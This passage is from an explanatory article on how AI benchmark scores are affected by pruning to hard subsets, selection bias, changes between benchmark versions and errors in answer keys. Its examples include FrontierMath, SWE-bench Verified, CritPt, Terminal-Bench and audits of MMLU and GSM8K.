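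Pruning changes averages. CritPt counts for 10% of the Intelligence Index, so an 11-point gap on the hard subset moves the index by 1.1 points. On all 70 problems, the same results would move it by about 0.6 points. Leaving out 30 problems gives each remaining one 1.75 times as much influence on the index, although CritPt's weight stays the same.

The clearest benefit is that a model needs 200 attempts instead of 350, at five attempts per problem. Readers can also see differences between models more easily when the scores aren't all close to the top of the scale.

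But the pruned set is worse at measuring weaker models. A small model might solve half of the 30 easier problems and almost none of the other 40, so the easier ones would give much more information about it. MathArena still finds its saturated competitions useful for testing smaller models and new research methods, even though GPT-5.5 scores 97% on them. Without its easy problems, a benchmark also can't show that a new model is worse at something older models did reliably. Running the retired problems once for each major release would guard against this and take little compute.

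To learn more about how two strong models differ, a designer needs new problems near the limit of their ability. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 83.8% to 78.9%, or about four tasks. On the 74 tasks of version 3.0, which the Terminal-Bench team made harder and more varied, Fable 5 led by 33.8% to 21.1%, or about nine tasks. By the simple formula, the lead grew from 0.8 to 1.7 standard errors. The new tasks increased the number of problems that separate the two models, which pruning does not do.

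However, new problems don't guarantee a gap between models. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra were 0.5 points apart on version 2.1 and 0.3 points apart on version 3.0. Grok 4.5 was slightly ahead of both on version 2.1 but about three points behind both on version 3.0. With so few tasks, that reversal could be due to chance, or it could be due to the wider range of work in version 3.0.

### Problems that survive by luck

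A rule that keeps only the problems that models failed will also keep some they could have solved, as the blogger shash42 warned. If each of four models solves a problem 10% of the time, the chance that all 16 attempts fail is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. The table gives this chance for other success rates, assuming independent attempts.

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that all 16 attempts fail |
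|---|---|
| 1% | 85% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 20% | 3% |

The same models will therefore score higher in a rerun, even though they haven't improved. Statisticians call this selection bias. The results used to choose the problems are no longer a fair measure of how well the models do on them.

For Apex, the problem counts give a rough upper limit on this effect. Of the 60 problems in Apex and its Shortlist, 12 went unsolved. If all 60 had been equally hard, a success rate of about 10% per attempt would have produced that split, and the same four models would average about 10% on Apex in a rerun. Some problems were surely harder than others, which lowers the expected average. The best score has since reached 80%, far more than luck in the selection can explain. Some of the rise may come from contamination, since the problems are from public competitions held in 2025.

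Filtering out the problems that certain models solve puts those models at a disadvantage, and rerunning them won't always show how large it is. Suppose two equally strong models each solve half of 200 problems. Each model solves the same problems on every run, but which ones it solves is unrelated to which ones the other solves. If a designer removes everything the first model solves, 100 problems remain. The first model will score 0% on them on every rerun, and the second will score about 50%.

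This bias is larger when companies' models have different weaknesses. None of the four models used to filter Apex came from Anthropic, so a Claude model of the same strength would probably have had an advantage when the set was new. An equally strong model outside the filter would gain little on a benchmark like AutoformBench, where the stronger model in a pair nearly always solved almost everything the weaker one did.

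Dropping only the problems that every model always solves causes much less bias. CritPt's rule dropped a problem only if the seven models solved it in all 35 attempts. A problem that each model solves 98% of the time has a 51% chance of at least one failure, and so of staying in the set. On such problems that stay in, the models' recorded success rate would average 96% instead of 98%. This bias affects only problems that the models almost always solve.

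Designers can remove the part of the bias that comes from luck by using one set of runs to choose problems and publishing scores from another. To reduce the rest, they can leave the models used to choose problems out of the ranking, or mark them on the leaderboard. These steps don't remove problems with wrong reference answers, which tend to end up in hard subsets because models fail them too.

### Subsets chosen with older models

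Researchers have studied a related kind of selection in more detail, which uses a small subset of problems to predict a model's score on the full benchmark. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, measuring how far the predicted scores were from the true ones. Each method could use older models' results on every problem, but a new model's results on at most 50.

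They tried this in two situations. In one, the older and newer models were random groups from the same collection, so they were about equally strong. In the other, the older models were the weakest half of the collection and the newer ones the strongest 30%, which is closer to what happens when a company releases a better model. The table gives the average errors in percentage points for five of the methods.

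| Method | Similar models, 50 problems | Stronger models, 50 problems | Stronger models, 200 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random problems | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random problems | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random subsets | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Clustering with item response theory (GP-IRT) | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Corrected average (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

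For similar models, regression was the best method. It uses the older models' results to estimate how scores on the 50 problems relate to the full score. It worked almost as well on random problems as on the best of 10,000 subsets, so choosing the problems carefully added little.

With stronger models, the same two methods had nearly three times the error of a plain average. The regression was trained only on weak models, so it had no examples of how a much better model's results relate to its full score. Using 200 problems instead of 50 hardly helped, because most of the error was systematic rather than random. The plain average doesn't depend on older models, so it was about as accurate for strong models as for the others.

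The only one of the ten more elaborate methods that still beat the plain average overall was AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting. It predicts the new model's result on every problem from the older models' results, then uses the predictions only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample:

Estimate = s + (1 − n/N) × (r − q)

Here s is the model's actual score on the n sampled problems, N is the number of problems in the full benchmark, q is the average prediction for the sampled problems, and r is the average prediction for the rest. Suppose a model solves 80% of 50 problems from a benchmark of 1,000, and the predictions average 70% for the sample and 66% for the rest. The sample was probably about four points easier than the rest, so the estimate for the full benchmark is 76.2%. If the predictions are all too low by the same amount, the error cancels.

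With stronger models, AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but it reduced the error by an average of only 13% with 50 problems and 2% with 200. Testing the model on more problems is more effective. A plain average of 100 random problems had an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for AIPW on 50. Zhang and colleagues say that doubling the random sample beats every method even with similar models, but their averages don't support this. The best method had an error of 2.7 points with 50 problems, compared with 3.3 for the plain average with 100.

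The jump from the weakest half to the strongest 30% is probably larger than the usual step from one release to the next. In an example with ImageNet, an image-recognition test, predictions got worse as the new models moved further beyond the old ones, so smaller steps should cause smaller errors. Zhang and colleagues also measured errors in scores, not rankings. A method that underestimated all strong models equally would still rank them correctly.

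That last possibility disappears when models start to solve every problem in the subset. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) presents a method that selects problems whose results are closely related to the full score but don't duplicate one another. It predicted scores better than competing methods on pass-or-fail benchmarks when it could learn from at least 30 models. But most of the problems it chose were of medium difficulty for those models, and it tended to predict scores that were too low for the strongest models and too high for the weakest. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao therefore advise against using such subsets on models much better or worse than the ones used to choose them.

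They also tested their method on model families it had not learned from, and it generally remained the best. On stronger models, however, Zhang and colleagues' approach did better. The method thus seems to work better on a new developer's models than on more capable ones.

Hard subsets such as Apex avoid prediction errors because their makers report the score on the subset itself, but this also makes them age as models improve. The MathArena team chose Apex problems at the limit of what the best models of August 2025 could solve, and within a year the best scores were 80% on Apex and 94% on the Shortlist. Adaptive tests age too, once their pool runs out of hard problems.

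### Benchmarks that keep changing

Some designers have concluded that benchmarks, like software, need continuous maintenance. The Terminal-Bench team argues that benchmarks are complex simulations with bugs, and that because building a new one is so difficult, it is better to keep repairing, pruning and extending the old one. For version 4.0, the team fixed 19 tasks. It also gave every task an eight-hour time limit, after trial runs with generous resources showed how much time and computing power agents needed. Frontier models now rarely run out of time, so scores depend less on the speed of a model's service.

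Repairing defective tasks can change scores considerably. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released the corrected set as version 2.1. Scores for 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the order of the agents stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958. Among 19 agents, a correlation that high still allows a typical shift of about 1.6 places, so the repairs could easily have changed which of two close agents came first.

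MathArena goes further and replaces whole benchmarks. *Beyond Benchmarks* calls it an evaluation platform, a permanent service that tests new models as they come out, retires tests that are no longer informative, adds new ones, and publishes the models' answers for people to inspect. Of the benchmarks in the first MathArena paper, the team still maintains only the one built from Project Euler, a website that posts new math problems that require programming every week.

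A platform needs a steady supply of problems. For ArXivMath, a test of research-level mathematics, a language model drafts about 200 questions a month from the summaries of new papers. Automatic checks remove questions that lack context or that a model could answer from earlier work, and a member of the team reviews the rest. About 30 questions pass. This process takes much less effort than the months of expert work behind FrontierMath. Because the papers are new, models are also unlikely to have trained on them.

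Thirty questions are too few to compare close models, though. A score of 74% on one month's set has a standard error of about 8 points. MathArena's published results combine 103 questions from four months, which reduces the standard error to about 4 points, but the oldest questions are then several months old and more likely to be in the training data of new models.

### Comparing scores across versions

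The main drawback of revising a benchmark is that scores from different versions aren't comparable. The rise in the top score on CritPt's original version reflects real progress, since both leading models faced the same problems. The Decoder reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview led an early evaluation by Artificial Analysis with 9.1%, and Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* now lists Claude Fable 5.2 first on that version with 35.7%.

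GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the hard subset of version 2, twice the best score on the original version, even though Artificial Analysis has removed the easier problems. CritPt's problems had also been revised, and models can now run code as they work. The published scores don't show how much each change contributed, and plotting all three figures on one chart would greatly overstate recent progress.

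Composite scores have the same problem. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 of its index, the top models scored 50 or less, compared with 73 on the previous version, according to VentureBeat. Version 5 also changed the apparent gap between companies. The best model with open weights (parameters that anyone can download, or soon will be able to) was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and is 12 points behind on version 5.

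Part of that change comes from a wider scale. The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings grew from 10 points on the old version to 20 on the new one, although the model is the same. Doubling the scale would turn a 3-point gap into a 6-point gap. The rest of the change presumably reflects the new mix of tests, some of which are especially hard for open models. On HLE-Diamond, for instance, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 68%. Both explanations could be true even if open models have not become worse.

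The simplest remedy is to keep the old version and label it clearly. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It keeps the earlier results for the hardest tier on a separate page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Artificial Analysis does the same for CritPt. An old version helps with comparisons over time only if someone keeps running new models on it, as Artificial Analysis did with Claude Fable 5.2.

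Terminal-Bench uses its version numbers to show which old results remain valid. A change in the first number, as from 3.0 to 4.0, means the tasks or working conditions have changed, so every model has to be run again. A change in the second means only the grading has changed, so the team can regrade stored work without rerunning the models. A change in the third, for example after a correction to the documentation, leaves all results valid. Artificial Analysis already lists a version 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks as 4.0 but updated grading programs.

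Terminal-Bench saves the files that agents submit, so they can be graded again without new runs. This can avoid a large expense, since Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its run for the version 4.0 leaderboard, and Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. But if the tasks themselves change, the models have to be run again, and older models may no longer be available.

When rerunning old models on a new version of a benchmark is too expensive, evaluators can use models tested on both versions to estimate how old scores compare with new ones. Models scored 2 points lower on average on version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience than on the original, but the median difference was only 0.6. A few models must have dropped much further than the rest, so subtracting 2 points from every old score would be too much for most models and too little for some.

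MathArena makes this kind of link with item response theory, which lets the team give a model an overall score without running it on every benchmark. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index, meant to track models over time on one continuous scale.

Such scales depend on the overlap between old and new tests. If the only models tested on both versions scored near zero on the new one or near 100% on the old one, their results are of little help in comparing the two. Errors also build up over successive revisions. If each link between versions has an independent standard error of 2 points, a comparison across four links has a standard error of 4 points.

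Ratings from direct comparisons between models need a different solution, because adding a model can change all the others' ratings. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office projects, Artificial Analysis fixes GPT-5.5 (medium effort) at 1,000 points and freezes each model's rating for the index when the model joins. It converts the rating to a share of the scale by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so the leader's 1,812 points become 65.6%. Artificial Analysis explains that freezing keeps each model's contribution to the index stable. Freezing also prevents later comparisons from correcting a rating that was too high or too low when the model joined.

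## What errors in the answer key do near the ceiling

New versions of a benchmark often correct its answer key, and these corrections matter more as models improve. A model can lose credit for a correct answer because the key is wrong, the question has a second reasonable reading, or the grading program doesn't recognise the answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem about the tension in a rope, to which GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6). The key had √6·P/18, which is the same quantity, but the grading program gave no credit.

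### How a few errors become most of the misses

If 3% of a test's problems are faulty in a way that makes every model fail them, the highest possible score is 97%. The table shows how much of a model's apparent failure comes from errors in the answer key.

| Sound problems the model solves | Reported score | Share of misses caused by the key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.5% | 6% |
| 80% | 77.6% | 13% |
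| 90% | 87.3% | 24% |
| 98% | 95.1% | 61% |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 86% |

A model that scores 95% on 1,000 problems has 50 misses, and 30 of them come from errors in the key. A successor that made half as many real mistakes, 10 instead of 20, would score 96%, and readers would think it had cut its failures by only a fifth.

These errors don't change the ranking if every model fails the same faulty problems, but they make it less reliable when some models happen to match the key. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 problems are ambiguous, and each of two models has an even chance of choosing the intended reading. Luck on those problems typically shifts the gap between the models by about four problems. If the models miss 5 and 10 of the sound problems, with none in common, the better one leads by 1.3 standard errors on those alone, but by only 0.9 on the whole test. Rerunning the test won't help if each model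 reads a question the same way every time. Stanford HAI warns that flawed questions can promote weaker models and penalise better ones.

### Why hard subsets collect faulty problems

Even a perfect model fails a problem with a wrong key, so selecting the problems that models fail also selects those with wrong keys. If 20 of 1,000 problems have wrong keys and another 40 are sound but unsolved, a filter for unsolved problems keeps 60, and a third of them have wrong keys, compared with 2% of the full set. No model could score above 67% on this subset. If the designer filters with stronger models that leave only 10 sound problems unsolved, two thirds of the subset has wrong keys. Rules that drop only the problems every model solves, such as the one for CritPt's hard subset, also keep the problems with wrong keys, but they keep more of the sound ones too.

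In 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, three to a task, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). If the other 362 tasks are sound, 16% of the full benchmark is seriously flawed, so the flawed share is more than three times as high among the hard tasks as in the benchmark overall.

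Most of the flaws were in the tests that check a model's code. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, so a working fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, which would have left only 2.7 points to gain. This may explain why the ten agents that Dong and colleagues compared scored so closely, between 76% and 80%.

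Some models still passed such tasks, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning included a detail that the tests required but the task description left out. That detail appeared in the software's release notes. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original repairs or task descriptions from memory. A flawed task can therefore favour a model that remembers the official solution over one that works out a different valid repair.

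OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Frontier models had nevertheless reached 80.3%, so they must have passed many of the broken tasks. One reason is that some tests accept incomplete repairs, so errors can raise scores as well as lower them.

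Ansari and colleagues had experts review 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. The experts attributed 86 of the failures to faulty questions or reference answers, four to the grader and only eight to the model. Removing those 86 questions raised the model's score from 47.3% on 202 questions to 78.7% on the remaining 116.

On CritPt, the same model went from 32.3% on 70 problems to 87.5% on 54 that the experts had checked and, where necessary, repaired. Most of this rise did not come from the repairs, because the model already scored 82.6% on 56 of the problems in their original wording when Ansari and colleagues graded it against their own solutions. They had no access to the official solutions, so they couldn't show where the official grading went wrong. Even so, the low scores on CritPt's original version are weak evidence that models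 struggle with such physics.

### Real failures in fifteen cleaned benchmarks

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tested the common assumption that the last few misses on an old benchmark are all label errors. They cleaned samples from fifteen benchmarks, including GSM8K, the high-school mathematics part of MMLU, and DROP. They call the results platinum benchmarks, meaning sets with so few errors that a perfect score is possible.

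For most of the sets, the researchers gave every question to several frontier models and checked by hand those that at least one model got wrong. If only the reference answer was wrong, they corrected it. They removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, such as a GSM8K question that began with ten cattle stalls and later had twenty. The table gives the results for seven of the sets, averaged over the models tested.

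| Benchmark | Questions sampled | Faulty | Errors per model before | Errors per model after | Share due to faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (reading) | 250 | 72 | 26.4 | 2.3 | 91% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 250 | 90 | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 300 | 30 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 300 | 27 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (pronouns) | 200 | 5 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |
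| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 20.5 | 19.5 | 5% |
| BIG-Bench logical deduction | 200 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0% |

Faults in the benchmarks caused more than half of the apparent errors on eight of the fourteen text benchmarks, and about 62% across all fourteen. (The fifteenth benchmark, a set of questions about images, had no single reference answer per question to compare.) The logical deduction set had no faults, probably because a program generated its questions and answers together.

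The GSM8K figures also show that faulty questions don't affect all models equally. Removing or correcting the 27 faulty questions reduced the average model's errors by only about five. Models often guessed the intended meaning, and whether they guessed right was partly luck.

The remaining failures were real mistakes by the models, and some were surprisingly basic. No model got all 274 cleaned GSM8K questions right. When asked which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two other models named the first event more than 85% of the time. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated that a school needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake 20% of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

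Those models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes, but they still fail on some sound questions. After the physics audit, Ansari and colleagues still had 45 questions, out of 462 in six cleaned sets, that GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly at most once in four attempts. One of them asked for the sum of three numbers. The model found all three (48, 16 and 128) on every attempt, but then added their reciprocals. Nobody could have picked out failures like this while faulty answer keys were causing most of the misses.

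### Errors in 42% of FrontierMath

Old benchmarks such as GSM8K relied on cheap labour or reused material, so their errors are a poor guide to those in sets that experts write. Errors in FrontierMath are much harder to explain that way, because more than 60 mathematicians contributed to it and other experts reviewed each problem for mistakes and ambiguity. At the benchmark's launch, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20.

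In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate. Three months later it found faults in two problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, one in the grader and the other in the problem statement. After the corrections, Epoch AI gave GPT-5.2 Pro credit for both. Each problem was worth 2.1 points, as much as the lead GPT-5 Pro had once held over the runner-up. A public problem was also misstated, and several models had been giving the right answer to the question as written.

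A much larger correction began in May 2026, when Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI thought most of the flags were valid. After a human review, it released version 2 in June, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, which together make up 42% of the original 350. The rate was no higher for the hardest problems, at 38% in Tier 4 compared with 43% in the three lower tiers.

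Not all of these errors were fatal, but even a third is more than six times the rate the second review had suggested. The low early estimate also affected what people concluded about models. By October 2025, models had solved 57% of the problems. Allowing for errors in 10%, Epoch AI judged that another 20% were probably too hard for the models available then. With fatal errors in a third of the problems, every problem in that 20% could have been faulty.

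Scores rose sharply around the time of the correction, partly because models improved. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4 of the old version. The later Tier 4 scores of about 90% would hardly have been possible on that version. If its 19 faulty Tier 4 problems were all unsolvable, the highest possible Tier 4 score was 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro had solved about three fifths of the sound problems.

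FrontierMath is the strongest evidence that answer keys written by experts can still contain errors. Epoch AI has since started auditing other benchmarks in an initiative called Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

### How far rechecking helps

Small benchmarks have the advantage of being easier to correct. Epoch AI rechecked all of FrontierMath and released the corrected set a month after announcing the review. Nobody could recheck all 14,042 questions in MMLU with the same care. But the errors in FrontierMath had stood for up to a year and a half, and Epoch AI needed help from AI models to find them.

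Qualified checkers are also scarce. Ansari and colleagues had a large team of physicists but checked only 56 of CritPt's 70 problems, because they lacked people with the right expertise. Minor errors got past even Riemann-Bench's two blind checks per problem.

If the aim is only to rank two models, experts need to recheck only the problems that at least one model missed. In the earlier example of 1,000 problems, one model solves 950, the other solves 930, and both solve 912, which leaves 88 to check. The models gave the same answer to each of the other 912, so correcting the key there would change both scores equally. This doesn't work for tasks graded by tests, because two different programs can pass the same weak test even if only one is correct.

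Even a complete check of an agent benchmark goes out of date. The release note for Terminal-Bench 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026) sorts the faults in the 28 repaired tasks into three kinds. Nine tasks relied on outside software or websites that had changed since the release. Eight gave agents too little computing power or time for at least one valid approach. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests, including one that asked for a PostgreSQL query but tested for Spark SQL, a different database query dialect.

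The largest gain from the repairs was 12.1 points, or almost 11 tasks, for Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code. Agents solved several tasks that none had solved before, leaving none of the 89 unsolved. If the repairs alone account for this, every task that had looked too hard for the agents was broken. The benchmark also got far more outside help than a private one would. Many of the fixes began with user reports, and the AI company Z.AI contributed to 11 of them.

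On the newest benchmarks, models' answers have led experts to find errors in their own work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them with web search. The researchers had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong. When the experts rechecked the problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with the model's.

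Near the ceiling, a score depends almost as much on the people who wrote the answer key as on the model. Each problem is worth two points, so three uncorrected errors in the key would have lowered Astra's score from 98% to 92%. Every other model also failed the one problem Astra missed, and Chandra and colleagues admit that its intended solution plays somewhat on the terms in the question.

### Letting models find the errors

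When strong models all give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key is usually wrong. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models from three companies. On 69 questions, all twelve agreed on an answer that differed from the key. Reviewers could settle 63 of these, and the key was wrong every time. The models' answer was right in 61 of those 63, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026).

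But this method misses many errors. Human experts had already corrected 85 keys in the same set of questions, and all twelve models' answers had differed from the key on only 34 of them. Reviewing every question that any model gets wrong, as Vendrow and colleagues did, catches more. It still misses faulty questions on which all the models agree with the key, for example because they make the same mistake as its author, so Vendrow and colleagues describe their error counts as lower bounds.

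Errors that survive this kind of review favour the models whose misses were reviewed. Suppose 30 of 1,000 keys are wrong, and a model's answers differ from 20 of them but match the other 10. Reviewing the model's misses corrects the 20 but leaves the 10, which still count in its favour. A better model that answers those 10 correctly is marked wrong on them, so it will score one percentage point lower if the two models do equally well on the other questions.

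The SWE-Bench Pro audit suggests that AI reviewers are also less likely than human engineers to notice faults that make a task too easy. OpenAI had AI agents and human engineers examine the same suspicious tasks. The agents, with a researcher making the final decision, marked 200 as broken, and the engineers marked 249. The largest difference was over tests that accept incomplete repairs, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Automated audits can still help with faults that people overlook. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents agents that search each task for hidden dependencies, gaps in the instructions and poor grading.

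The ranking can also depend on which model's failures are reviewed. For Humanity's Last Exam, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, so faulty questions it passed stayed in the set. Judging by the average scores, GPT-5.6 Sol lost about four correct answers when 86 questions were removed, while Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about seven each. The difference may be due to chance, but reviewing only one model's failures would tend to produce it.

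The key and the models can also share errors from the start. Some of TheoPhysEval's contributors used AI tools to solve their own problems. If a tool made a mistake that the contributor missed, a related model might repeat the mistake and get credit for it.

The best protection is to have experts check some of the problems that models pass, without seeing the models' answers. If experts check 100 such problems at random from a large set and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, which is larger than most gaps between leading models. Lowering that limit to 0.5% takes about 600 problems with no errors. On a set of 50, experts can check every problem.
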